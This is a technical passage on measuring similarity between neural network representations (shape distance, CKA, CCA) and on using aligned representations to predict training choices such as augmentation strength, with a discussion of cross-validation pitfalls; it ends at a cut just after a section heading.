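The procedure is useful only if separately trained networks differ mainly by a rotation. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, tested this with forty image networks, ten for each combination of two architectures and two datasets. For each group of ten, they fitted one common representation and a separate rotation for every network, then checked the fit on held-out images. In the last hidden layer of small networks with two convolutional layers, the common representation accounted for 91% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100. The fit was worse in the early layers of these networks and in ResNet-18, a deeper network that He and colleagues also used. Even after alignment, representations from such networks will still vary a good deal between training runs.

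One could remove more of that variation by allowing any invertible linear transformation, which can stretch some directions more than others. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older statistical method, allows such transformations when comparing representations. Klabunde and colleagues report that its supporters argue these transformations should not count as differences because the network's next layer could undo them.

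*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues against similarity measures that ignore all invertible linear transformations. These transformations include stretching, which affects training because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Rotating the activations, by contrast, doesn't change the distribution of possible training runs if the random initial weights favour no direction. Such measures also generally cannot tell any two representations apart when a layer has at least as many units as there are example inputs.

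The looser comparison, CCA, would be a mistake for detecting noise anyway. Doubling the second coordinate of the aligned B turns it into A, so CCA measures an angle of zero between them and misses the trace of the noise. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives an even looser definition, which counts two representations as similar when neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. A and B also meet this definition, since each can be calculated from the other.

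### What alignment discards

Alignment also discards each representation's overall scale, average response and orientation, and some traces of training may appear only in those properties.

Dividing by the norm removes any uniform shrinkage, such as that in the linear model with equal variances. It can also make a difference harder to interpret, because it preserves only the proportions between images. In the table, image 1 appears to have moved outwards from 0.50 to 0.63, although its raw activation is 1 in both networks. A researcher who suspects that the scale matters can add the norm to the data as an extra column, or skip the division. Williams and colleagues define a distance that compares size and shape together.

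Centring removes any shift that is the same for all inputs. If training with augmentation raised a unit's activation by 0.3 on every photograph, the aligned representation would not show it. The next layer could cancel such a shift by adjusting its biases, so the shift need not affect what the network computes, but it would still be evidence about the network's training.

The loss of orientation matters most for properties of single units. For example, an image with activations (1, 0) activates one unit, but after a 45-degree rotation its activations are (0.71, 0.71), so it activates two. Alignment therefore does not preserve sparsity, which smoothed and randomly wrong labels increased in the networks for handwritten digits. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the response patterns of individual units recur across networks more often than expected by chance, and that measures which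 ignore rotation miss this. The raw activations may therefore contain a trace of the training procedure even when a probe fails on the aligned representations.

### Equal shape and decodable information

Rotating, shifting or rescaling the activations does not change what a linear decoder can extract about the inputs. Suppose a ridge regression predicts $z$ as $Xw$, where $z$ holds one number per input, such as 1 for animals and 0 for vehicles. If the activations are rotated to $XO$, the coefficients $O^\top w$ give the same predictions, because $(XO)(O^\top w) = Xw$. They also have the same squared size as $w$, so the penalty does not change. The constant in the regression absorbs any shift, and adjusting the strength of the penalty makes up for a change of scale. Two networks with equal shape therefore contain the same linearly decodable information about the inputs.

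Real networks never have exactly equal shapes. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, worked out what follows when shapes are merely close. They fit a decoder to each of two networks for the same target and take the squared difference between the two sets of predictions, averaged over random targets. For the decoder that ridge regression approaches, up to scale, as its penalty grows, the average $D$ obeys

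$$\frac{P^4}{R} \;\le\; D \;\le\; \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{R}$$

Here $P$ is the straight-line distance between the two aligned pre-shapes, so $P^2 = 2 - 2\cos\rho$. The number $R$ measures how many directions the difference between the networks spreads over, and it is never below 2. For networks A and B, $P^2$ is 0.103 and $R$ is 2, so $D$ must lie between 0.005 and 0.20, and its actual value is 0.18.

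A small shape distance thus guarantees that the two decoders nearly agree on average. The reverse holds only when $R$ is small. If the difference spreads thinly over many directions, two networks can have quite different shapes and still give nearly the same predictions for a typical target. A network-level probe could therefore detect a difference in shape that hardly affects what an average decoder predicts about the photographs.

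The theorem concerns properties of inputs, such as whether a photograph shows an animal. It doesn't cover whether shapes change regularly with the amount of training noise, which we can learn only from experiments on trained networks. He and colleagues found such regularity only when they aligned the networks, even among networks trained from the same seed.

### Large layers

The decomposition requires a lot of computation in wide layers. A convolutional layer in an image network might produce 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers for each photograph. Flattening these grids gives 32,768 units, so the matrix $Z_0^\top Z_i$ has over a billion entries. Decomposition time grows with the cube of the number of units.

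He and colleagues therefore reduced every representation with more than 1,000 units to its first 1,000 principal components. These are perpendicular directions through the cloud of points, ordered by how much the points vary along them. For a representation with 32,768 units, this reduces the computation needed for the decomposition by a factor of about 35,000. The components retained at least 75% of the variance in every representation they studied.

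Up to a quarter of the variance may therefore be missing, and it is missing from the weak directions. In the linear model those were the directions that noise shrank most, so the reduction could remove part of the trace. On the other hand, weak directions are also the least reproducible. When Kornblith and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights, the networks mainly shared the directions of largest variance. In the penultimate layer there were about ten of these, as many as there are classes. Dropping weak directions probably removes many quirks of individual training runs along with any trace. (In a fair test, the networks held out for prediction must not influence the choice of components or of the reference.)

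Principal components also help when networks differ in width, because aligning their representations by rotation requires the same number of columns in each. The alternative is to add columns of zeros to the narrower representation. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) compares layers of different sizes by mapping them to a common number of dimensions.

The number of inputs also matters, because a rotation in many dimensions can match accidental features of a small sample and make two networks look more alike than they are. Williams and colleagues found that the distance between flattened convolutional layers was still rising when they used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They propose rotating only the channels (the separate grids) and leaving positions within the image alone. In the example, this reduces the rotation from 32,768 dimensions to 128, and the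 distance settles with fewer images. It also detects a difference between two networks that are identical except that one scrambles the positions in its grids in the same way for every image, whereas the flattened distance between them would be zero.

### Other ways to compare networks

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching units altogether. For each network, one first computes a table of the similarities between all pairs of inputs, $XX^\top$, where $X$ is centred. The tables have one row and one column per input, so those of different networks are directly comparable. For A and B they are

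$$AA^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad BB^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.25 & -0.25 \\ 0 & 0 & -0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The quarter turn has vanished without any alignment, and the weaker response to images 3 and 4 is plain to see. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. Kornblith and colleagues show that one can calculate it without writing the tables out:

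$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

For A and B this is 0.86. Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten networks with the same architecture and different initial weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. The most similar layer was the right one 99.3% of the time with CKA, and 1.4% of the time with CCA, scored by its average correlation.

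Like shape distance, CKA ignores position, scale, rotation and reflection. But it gives one number per pair of networks, and a regression needs a list of numbers for each network. Each network's distance from a reference is not enough, because two networks can differ from the reference in opposite ways and still be equally far from it. If network C is like A but halves the distances of images 1 and 2, where B halves those of 3 and 4, then B and C are both 18.4 degrees from A and both have a CKA of 0.86 with it. The aligned vectors of B and C, however, are 36.9 degrees apart.

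One way around this is to flatten the similarity tables themselves, but 10,000 photographs give 100 million entries per network, ten times as many as the aligned representations with 1,000 components. Williams and colleagues instead applied multidimensional scaling to shape distances. This method, which would also work with CKA, assigns coordinates to each network so that the distances between the coordinates approximate the measured ones. About twenty coordinates were enough for 2,000 networks from NAS-Bench-101, a database of image classifiers with different architectures. Ridge regression on the coordinates predicted the networks' test accuracy moderately well, even from the first layer, whose architecture is identical in all of them. This was already a network-level probe, though it predicted accuracy rather than a training choice. Unlike aligned representations, such coordinates no longer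 refer to particular images. He and colleagues used aligned representations, so they could look up which photographs' representations a given augmentation had moved most.

The measure used for this kind of scaling should behave like a distance, but one minus a similarity score may violate the triangle inequality. For example, for three directions in a plane at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, one minus the cosine is 0.015 for each neighbouring pair but 0.060 for the outer pair, which is more than the two smaller values combined. Williams and colleagues found that a score of this type violated the inequality for about 10% of the pairs they sampled in NAS-Bench-101. Using the angle instead of the cosine fixes this, including for CKA.

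Permutation matching only reorders the units, so it preserves sparsity and other properties of single units. Finding the best order is a standard problem that computers solve quickly, and *Soft Matching Distance* extends the method to networks of different sizes by letting a unit partially match several others. However, permutation matching can miss similarities spread across units. For A and B, swapping the units of B puts the images on the right axes but leaves images 3 and 4 on the wrong sides.

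| Method | Differences it ignores, besides position and scale | Angle between A and B | One vector per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | None | 90.0° | Yes |
| Permutation matching | Order of units | 71.6° | Yes |
| CKA | Rotation and reflection | 31.0° | Only with an extra step |
| Shape distance | Rotation and reflection | 18.4° | Yes |
| CCA | Any invertible linear transformation | 0.0° | Yes |

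The angle for CKA is between similarity tables, so it is not on the same scale as the others. Such measures also disagree about real networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, reports that they often conflict even on whether networks that differ only in random initialisation learn similar representations.

The cheapest option is to describe each layer by a summary statistic that rotation does not affect. One is the participation ratio, which Harvey and colleagues describe as a measure of effective dimensionality. With $S = X^\top X$ for centred activations, it is

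$$\frac{(\mathrm{Tr}\, S)^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(S^2)}$$

The participation ratio is 2 for network A, which spreads its images equally in two directions, and 1.47 for network B. A regression on a few such numbers needs far fewer networks than a regression on ten million. But network C also has a participation ratio of 1.47, so a probe that used only this number could not distinguish a training choice that weakens the response to images 1 and 2 from one that weakens the response to images 3 and 4.

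## Predicting augmentation strength from clean CIFAR-10 images

After alignment, each network is represented by a single list of numbers, and a regression can predict a training choice from that list. He and colleagues used this method to predict the strength of data augmentation. Their experiment is close to the case of the finished classifier and the folder of unaltered photographs, but is easier in that all the networks in the regression started from the same random seed.

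### The regression

He and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying only the augmentation and keeping the architecture, seed, optimizer, batch size (256) and number of epochs (100) fixed. In one series they added Gaussian noise to the whole image and varied its standard deviation σ. In another they used Patch Gaussian, which has two settings, the width $C$ of the noisy square and the noise level $s$ inside it. When the square is as wide as the image, this is ordinary Gaussian noise. When $s$ is very large, the noise hides everything inside the square, and the method resembles Cutout.

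After training, He and colleagues ran the 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images through every network and recorded the responses after layer 2, the second of ResNet-18's four main stages. They reduced, aligned and flattened these responses, then fitted a ridge regression to predict the augmentation setting. They tested the regression with leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting it on all the networks but one and predicting the setting of the one left out.

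The paper presents the result as scatter plots of predicted against true settings, with the points near the diagonal. It reports that a linear regression predicts both the noise level σ and the patch size well, but does not comment on the noise level inside the patch.

Neither the paper nor its abstract on the ICLR conference site gives an error value for these predictions, the number of networks in the regression, or the ridge penalty. So readers can't tell how large a typical error is compared with the gap between neighbouring noise levels, or how He and colleagues chose the penalty. They also don't report the accuracy of the networks in the regression. Strong noise can lower accuracy on CIFAR-10, so accuracy alone might predict part of the noise level.

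### Ordered trajectories

This kind of regression works best if a gradual change in augmentation moves the representation gradually and in a fairly constant direction. To see whether it does, He and colleagues computed the shape distance between every pair of networks. They then placed the networks in a 200-dimensional space using multidimensional scaling and plotted the directions in which the networks differed most. The networks trained with Gaussian noise lay along a smooth curve in order of σ. Those trained with Patch Gaussian formed an orderly surface, with patch size and noise level as its two dimensions.

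He and colleagues then computed the distances again without the rotation, and the order disappeared from both the distances and the plots. The rotation was needed even though the networks had the same initial weights and nearly the same training, which might have been expected to keep their units in the same roles. They point to recent work on a "butterfly effect" in training, in which a tiny change early on leads two runs to quite different solutions.

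The reduction to principal components is another possible explanation. A principal component has no fixed sign, since a direction and its opposite describe the same line, and components with similar variance can change places or mix. If He and colleagues calculated the components separately for each network, two nearly identical networks could end up with very different coordinates, and the rotation would be correcting differences that the reduction introduced. The paper does not specify whether the networks had separate components or shared ones. Computing unaligned distances on the original 32,768 units would test this explanation, and would take little compute because these distances need no matrix decomposition.

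He and colleagues compared aligned and unaligned responses only in the distances and plots. They do not report a regression on unaligned responses, so one might still work for networks from a single seed.

### How the effect compares with a new seed

Someone who examines a finished classifier usually doesn't know its seed. He and colleagues trained networks with Patch Gaussian from three seeds, over a range of patch sizes and noise levels, to compare the effect of augmentation with that of a new seed. This time they used the penultimate layer, and they tested a vision transformer (ViT) as well as ResNet-18. A ViT processes an image as a sequence of small tiles.

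Let $X_0^{(i)}$ be the representation matrix of the network with seed $i$ and no augmentation, and $X_p^{(i)}$ that of the network with the same seed and augmentation setting $p$. With $\rho$ for the shape distance, He and colleagues define

$$D_{\text{aug}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\rho(X_0^{(i)}, X_p^{(i)}) + \rho(X_0^{(j)}, X_p^{(j)})\Big)$$

$$D_{\text{seed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\rho(X_0^{(i)}, X_0^{(j)}) + \rho(X_p^{(i)}, X_p^{(j)})\Big)$$

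$D_{\text{aug}}$ is the average distance between networks that share a seed but differ in augmentation, and $D_{\text{seed}}$ is the average distance between networks that share their augmentation but differ in seed. Suppose, for example, that adding noise moves the network with seed 42 by 30 degrees and the one with seed 43 by 34 degrees, while the two plain networks are 24 degrees apart and the two noisy ones are 26 degrees apart. Then $D_{\text{aug}}$ is 32 degrees and $D_{\text{seed}}$ is 25 degrees, so adding noise has a larger effect than changing the seed.

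He and colleagues raised $s$ while keeping the patch 12 or 24 pixels wide, and averaged both quantities over the three pairs of seeds. The two were about equal until around $s = 0.2$, a standard deviation of about 51 on the scale of 256 brightness levels. Below that point, switching on the augmentation without changing the seed moved the representation about as far as changing the seed did.

The value of 0.2 should not be applied to the regression, which used another layer. It also comes from noise in a square that covers at most 14% or 56% of a CIFAR-10 image. The effect of noise over the whole image might exceed that of the seed at a lower noise level.

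A large seed effect also doesn't necessarily make a probe fail, because a probe depends on direction as well as distance. The space of shapes for 10,000 photographs and 1,000 components has about 9.5 million dimensions. A displacement in a random direction would have only about one three-thousandth of its length along any one axis, so it would barely change a reading along the axis of augmentation strength. But real differences between seeds are unlikely to point in random directions. They may be concentrated in the same features that noise affects, in which case they would change the reading considerably.

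There is some evidence that augmentation has a similar effect in every seed. The three seeds had similar trajectories in the plots, and the table of distances between all the networks showed a similar pattern for each seed. A regression fitted on two seeds could therefore plausibly work on a third. He and colleagues did not report such a test, although they had trained the networks needed for it.

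### Recognising the same noise across seeds

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) did compare noise levels across seeds, though without a probe. Their paper, *ReSi*, tests 24 measures of similarity between representations. In one test, they trained networks in groups of five, with a different amount of augmentation for each group. The networks in each group differed only in seed. A good measure should give two networks from the same group a higher similarity score than two from different groups. As in the work of He and colleagues, all the networks processed clean test data.

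For images, the augmentation was Gaussian noise with a variance of up to 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000. These limits correspond to standard deviations of 32, 45 and 63 on the 256-level brightness scale, or 0.12, 0.18 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fifteen networks form 105 pairs, of which 30 have the same noise level. The researchers ranked the pairs by similarity and scored the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all 30 same-noise pairs come first and averages about 0.29 for a random order.

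For the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, trained on a hundred ImageNet classes, *ReSi* gives scores of 0.71 for shape distance and 0.90 for CKA. Representational similarity analysis, which also compares tables of similarities between inputs but uses only their rank order, scored 0.98. The amount of training noise therefore affects responses to clean images in a way that is recognisable across different seeds. Shape distance, which He and colleagues chose, detected this effect much less well than the other two measures. A version that keeps the overall scale of the activations scored only 0.58, so dividing by the norm seems to have helped.

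In the earlier example of networks A and B, CCA missed the effect of noise because it ignores stretching. The eigenspace overlap score also ignores stretching and every other invertible linear transformation, yet it reached 0.93. In the networks tested here, noise must therefore have changed which properties of a picture a weighted sum of the units can express, in addition to stretching the representation.

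The high scores came from a test that was easier than it might seem, because one could also have sorted the networks, at least roughly, by their accuracy on clean pictures. Networks trained with more noise were less accurate, and the researchers kept only three of the five noise levels they had tried so that the groups would be well separated in accuracy. They left out vision transformers because their groups overlapped.

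Results in other domains were mixed. In networks that classify the nodes of a graph, trained with a random share of the connections removed, shape distance scored 0.76 and CKA 0.75, where chance is again 0.29. The researchers also took BERT, a language model, and trained two groups of five models further to judge the sentiment of film reviews, one group on unaltered sentences and the other on heavily altered ones. Shape distance scored 0.52 and CKA 0.61, where chance is 0.44 because there are only two groups. The models within each group started from different pretrained versions of BERT, and the differences between those versions may have hidden most of the effect.

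### Can the type of augmentation be recognised?

So far the type of augmentation was known and only its strength had to be predicted. To compare types, He and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with eight augmentations, one at a time and at four strengths each. These were rotation, shear, random crops, colour changes, grayscale conversion, Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (which turns random pixels black or white) and Cutout. Most settings were mild. For example, the largest Cutout square was 8 pixels wide.

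They then measured the angle between the paths along which two types of augmentation move the representation, as seen from the network without augmentation. Let $Z_0$ be that network's pre-shape, $Z_i^*$ the aligned pre-shape of an augmented network, and $\rho_i$ the shape distance between them. The direction from the first to the second is

$$V_i = \frac{\rho_i}{\sin \rho_i}\,\big(Z_i^* - \cos(\rho_i)\, Z_0\big)$$

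and the angle between two such directions follows from their inner product:

$$\theta_{1,2} = \arccos\left(\frac{\langle V_1, V_2 \rangle}{\|V_1\|_F\, \|V_2\|_F}\right)$$

In the earlier example, networks B and C differ from A in exactly opposite ways, so the angle between them, measured at A, is 180 degrees. If two augmentations changed the representation in the same way, the angle would be 0 degrees.

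The measured angles, averaged over the steps of each path, were between about 60 and 81 degrees. Augmentation types of the same family, such as geometric changes or noise, tended somewhat to cluster. He and colleagues note that two random directions in a space this large are almost always very close to 90 degrees apart, and suggest that the smaller angles could indicate a real similarity between augmentations.

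But 90 degrees is probably the wrong standard of comparison, because all the paths start from the same network. That network has its own accidental features, and the paths away from it all lead away from those features, which makes them look alike. Suppose that two training runs differ by a distance $d$ through accident alone, and that each of two augmentations adds an effect of length $a$, with all accidents and effects perpendicular to one another. If we ignore the curvature of the space, the angle between the paths is given by

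$$\cos\theta = \frac{d^2/2}{d^2 + a^2}$$

If the augmentations have no effect, the three networks form an equilateral triangle and the angle is 60 degrees. The angle grows to 76 degrees when the effect is as large as the accidental distance, and to 81 degrees when it is one and a half times as large. Unrelated augmentations could therefore produce the whole range that He and colleagues measured. Accidental differences may well be this large here, since mild Patch Gaussian moved the representation no further than a new seed did. One could check this by measuring the same angles for networks trained without augmentation that differ only in the order of their training data.

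He and colleagues also tested whether the angles relate to the networks' behaviour. They averaged the predicted probabilities of networks from two augmentation paths, and compared the accuracy of this combination with the average accuracy of the individual networks. Pairs of augmentations with larger angles tended to gain more accuracy. Combining networks helps when they make different mistakes, so this suggests that larger angles go with larger differences in behaviour. But a stronger augmentation could increase both the angle and the difference in mistakes, so the result doesn't establish that each augmentation type has its own direction.

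He and colleagues did not fit a classifier to predict the type of augmentation. If the angles do reflect shared effects, a probe fitted only to networks trained with noise might predict noise for a network trained with another augmentation, such as shearing. At 60 degrees, half of any movement along one path is also movement along the other, and at 81 degrees about a sixth is. A regression fitted to networks with many types of augmentation could learn to discount the shared part.

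### Which layers and which photographs change

A probe's success may also depend on the layer. *Understanding the Benefits of Image Augmentations* (2023) examined this earlier with CKA. For each residual network architecture, the researchers trained two networks without augmentation from different initial weights, and ten more with different augmentations or combinations of them. They measured the impact of an augmentation on a layer as the percentage by which CKA fell below its value for the two plain networks:

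$$\text{impact} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CKA}(\text{aug}, \text{none}_1) + \mathrm{CKA}(\text{aug}, \text{none}_2)}{2\,\mathrm{CKA}(\text{none}_1, \text{none}_2)}$$

For instance, if the two plain networks have a CKA of 0.90 in some layer and the augmented network has an average CKA of 0.72 with them, the impact is 20%. The calculation uses the effect of different initial weights as its baseline, much as He and colleagues later did with $D_{\text{seed}}$. However, small impacts are hard to interpret because a single pair of plain networks doesn't show how much the baseline varies.

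The pattern across layers depended on the network's depth. Augmentations that combine two pictures, such as mixup (which blends both the pictures and their labels), had more impact than those that alter a single picture. In networks initialized with ImageNet weights, the later layers changed more than the early ones. A layer that augmentation changes a lot is a natural place to try a probe, but a single CKA value is not enough to determine whether the change grows steadily with augmentation strength.

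He and colleagues measured how far the representations of individual images move between two aligned networks. One was a plain ResNet-18, and the other was a ResNet-18 trained from the same seed with a 3% chance of converting each training image to grayscale. In both layers they examined, the representations of a few images moved much more or much less than average.

In layer 2, the photographs that moved most shared visible features, such as brightly coloured backgrounds and diagonal edges. In the penultimate layer, He and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in the photographs, although the movements were concentrated in fewer directions. If the layer 2 pattern proves reliable, an investigator who suspects a certain augmentation could choose photographs sensitive to it. So far the evidence for the pattern comes only from pairs of single networks, and with an augmentation this mild, much of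 the movement could be accidental.

### Repetitions and untested cases

He and colleagues repeated parts of the work with other networks and augmentations, but the regression appears only in the original experiment.

| Networks | Augmentation | What He and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, one seed | Gaussian noise, Patch Gaussian | Distances, plots and regression |
| ResNet-18 and ViT, three seeds | Patch Gaussian | Distances, plots and comparison with seeds |
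| VGG and DenseNet, two other image architectures | Patch Gaussian | Repetition of the seed experiment |
| ResNet-18 | Cutout with random crops, rotation with shear | Distances and plots |
| ResNet-18, pretrained and then fine-tuned on ImageNet | Cutout | Distances and plots |
| ResNet-18 | Eight types, one at a time | Plots, angles and gains from combining networks |

The repetitions show similar ordered structure, so the trajectories are not specific to ResNet-18 or to noise. Cutout with crops and rotation with shear produced different geometric patterns. Ordered distances make a successful regression more likely but don't guarantee it. If a path bends back on itself, the networks can lie along it in order even though no weighted sum of their coordinates rises steadily with augmentation strength.

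He and colleagues did not test whether a regression fitted on some seeds predicts the augmentation of networks trained from another seed, or whether one fitted on ResNet-18 works for VGG. They also did not try to predict the strengths of two types of augmentation when both vary. The Patch Gaussian networks come closest, since patch size and noise level both change, but these are two settings of one method.

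He and colleagues kept the other training settings fixed for each architecture, so the regression cannot show whether noise and weight decay, which are indistinguishable in the linear model, can be told apart in ResNet-18. Testing this would require a second series of networks in which weight decay varies independently of the noise. He and colleagues propose using the same geometry to study optimizers and regularisation, but their experiments cover only image classifiers and standard augmentations.

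## Testing the prediction on held-out networks

When the data has a few dozen networks and millions of columns, only a probe's predictions for left-out networks count as evidence. The score on those predictions depends heavily on which networks the researcher leaves out.

### Why a perfect fit is no evidence

The ridge formula given earlier contains a matrix with one row and one column per activation. With ten million activations per network, that matrix would have $10^{14}$ entries. An equivalent formula needs only one row and one column per network. Let $X$ hold one network per row, with the average subtracted from every column, and let $y$ hold the settings with their average $\bar{y}$ subtracted. Then

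$$\hat{w} = X^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y, \qquad K = X X^\top$$

Each entry of $K$ is the inner product of two networks' vectors, which measures how similarly the two differ from the average network. For 40 networks $K$ has 1,600 entries, and a computer inverts it almost instantly. The prediction for a new network is

$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = \bar{y} + k^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y$$

where $k$ lists the new network's similarity to each network in the fit. For the networks in the fit themselves, the predictions are $\bar{y} + K(K + \lambda I)^{-1} y$. When the penalty is small, the two matrices nearly cancel, and every network gets back almost exactly its own label, whatever that label is.

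Suppose someone trains five networks with noise strengths of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, but the noise has no effect, so the networks differ only by chance. Chance differences in millions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so let the five vectors be exactly perpendicular, each of length 1. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a regression on all five networks predicts 0.398 for the fifth, an error of 0.002. A regression on only the first four predicts their average noise strength, 0.15, because $k$ is zero for the fifth network. Its error is 0.25.

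One can calculate the second error without repeating the fit. As Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, explains, the error for a left-out point is exactly

$$\frac{e_i}{1 - h_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the error when the point is included in the fit, and $h_i$ is its leverage, which measures how strongly a point's own label affects its prediction. The leverages are the diagonal entries of $\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$. In the example the leverage is 0.992, so the fitted prediction depended almost entirely on the point's own label. Dividing $e_i = 0.00198$ by $1 - h_i = 0.00792$ gives a held-out error of 0.25. The shortcut requires that the penalty and the networks' vectors stay the same when a network is removed.

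Leave-one-out cross-validation fits one regression for each network. Its score evaluates the fitting procedure. For future cases, *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* recommends using another regression, fitted to all the data.

### The trap in leave-one-out scores

In the example, a probe without any information predicts the average of the other four settings. Its predictions still depend on the setting left out:

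| True strength | Average of the other four | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.250 | −0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.225 | −0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.150 | 0.250 |

Leaving out a strong setting lowers the average of the rest, so the predictions fall in a straight line as the true strength rises. Their correlation with the truth is −1. The usual measure of accuracy,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

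is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the overall average. Here it is $1 - 0.156/0.100$, or −0.56. It falls below zero because the overall average in the denominator includes the setting that the predictor had to do without. With $n$ networks, the value for this predictor is

$$R^2 = -\frac{2n-1}{(n-1)^2}$$

which is −0.05 for 40 networks. The correlation stays at −1 however many networks there are. Anyone who squares it and reports the result as "variance explained" would give a perfect score to a predictor that never looked at a representation.

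*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2025) proves that this negative correlation between the training average and the left-out label arises in every leave-one-out analysis. In its tests on random data, a penalised logistic regression should have ranked members of the two classes at chance, a score of 0.5, but its average score was 0.23. With the heaviest penalties the score was 0, because those models predict little besides the training average. Someone who uses this score to choose the penalty will therefore tend to pick one that is too weak. A respondent in *Recent paper*, a discussion on the forum for the statistics software Stan, replies that the problem has long been known and is smaller for smooth measures of error.

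Since the bias usually lowers scores, it is more likely to hide a weak trace than to create one. Researchers can correct for it in several ways:

- *Change the baseline.* Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, define $R^2$ as a comparison with a model that knows only the average and must also predict unseen cases. Their formula raises the score in the example from −0.56 to −0.04. Dividing by the squared errors of the left-out averages themselves gives exactly 0.
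- *Rebalance the fit.* Austin and colleagues drop a second data point to bring the training average back towards the overall one. On an evenly spaced grid this is the mirror-image setting. When 0.4 is left out, one also drops 0, and the remaining average is 0.2. The drawback is that the fit now covers an even narrower range of strengths.
- *Leave out balanced groups.* If every group of left-out networks contains each strength once, the training average never changes and the bias disappears.

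Austin and colleagues advise against correcting each prediction by subtracting the training average, because this sometimes made models look better than they were.

Correlation also ignores the scale of the predictions. A strong ridge penalty might produce predictions of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 for the five networks. The correlation with the truth is 1, but $R^2$ is 0.75, and the prediction for the strongest setting is off by 25%. Tipton shows that the squared correlation generally overstates accuracy when predictions are miscalibrated in this way. It is best to report the average error in the units of the setting as well.

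### How uncertain a score is

*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) measured how far cross-validated accuracy strays from true accuracy in brain-scan classification studies, which also have few data points and many columns. For two-way classification, the margin of error is about ±15 percentage points with 30 samples, ±10 with 100 and ±3 with 1,000. The spread of scores across repeated fits understates this margin because the fits share most of their data. *Cross-validation* (2021) reports that the usual confidence intervals can miss the true error two to three times as often as they should.

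Those margins do not apply directly to a regression on noise strength, but the standard formula for correlations gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If the correlation between predicted and true strength is 0.8 across 12 networks, the 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.94. With 40 networks it runs from 0.65 to 0.89. The formula assumes independent predictions, so the real intervals are probably wider.

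Small samples also make it easy to find a good score by trying many analyses. Varoquaux took brain scans from 12 sessions and switched the labels in every other session, so that the correct accuracy was 50%. Almost 50 standard analyses gave between 44% and 52% on all the sessions, but some gave as much as 71% on subsets of four sessions. The same can happen with a network-level probe, since the researcher can vary the layer, the number of principal components, the reference network and the penalty. The safest course is to fix these choices before looking at any score, or to report every combination.

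### Which networks to leave out

A score also means little without knowing how the left-out networks differ from those in the fit.

| Left-out networks | Networks in the fit | What good predictions demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| All with one middle strength | Weaker and stronger settings | Interpolation |
| All with the greatest strengths | Weaker settings only | Extrapolation |
| All from one seed | The same strengths, other seeds | Transfer to a new random start |
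| All of one architecture | The same strengths, other architectures | Transfer to a new design |

Leaving out one network at a time, as He and colleagues did, mostly tests interpolation. Networks at the ends of the grid require extrapolation, so their errors should be listed separately. If a study has several seeds per strength, leaving out a single network is not enough, because the probe is still fitted on other networks with the same strength and only has to match the left-out network to them.

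**Extrapolation.** The linear model from the theory of training noise shows how much harder extrapolation can be than interpolation. A feature with variance 0.25 has a response of $0.25/(0.25+s^2)$ when the noise variance is $s^2$. An ordinary regression that predicts the noise variance from this response, fitted to models trained at noise variances of 0, 0.25 and 0.75, predicts 0.57 for a model trained at 0.5. When the regression is refitted with the model trained at 0.5 included, it predicts 0.74 for a model trained at 2. Since the response never drops below zero, the refitted regression cannot predict more than 0.84, however strong the noise was.

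Some tests that appear to require extrapolation only require interpolation. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning* (2025) examined such tests in materials science and found that most of the supposedly novel test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. To check for this with networks, one can compare the shape distance between each held-out network and its nearest neighbour in the fit with the typical distance between neighbouring networks used in the fit.

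All networks trained from one seed should be on the same side of the split, because a probe could otherwise recognise the seed instead of the training procedure. Brain researchers face a similar problem when they scan each person several times. A classifier can recognise the person instead of the condition, so Varoquaux advises keeping all of a person's sessions on the same side. A probe meant for finished classifiers with unknown training should at least be tested on new seeds, since an investigator would rarely have other networks from the same seed. With three seeds, this test has only three independent repetitions, no matter how many strengths there are.

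When the held-out networks have a new architecture, the alignment has to match features that may have no counterpart in it. A study of two architectures can only fit the probe on one and test it on the other, which is weak evidence about a third. The probe may also rank the strengths correctly but get their values wrong if one architecture responds more strongly to noise than another. The correlation and the average error are both worth reporting in this case.

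### Leaks and their remedies

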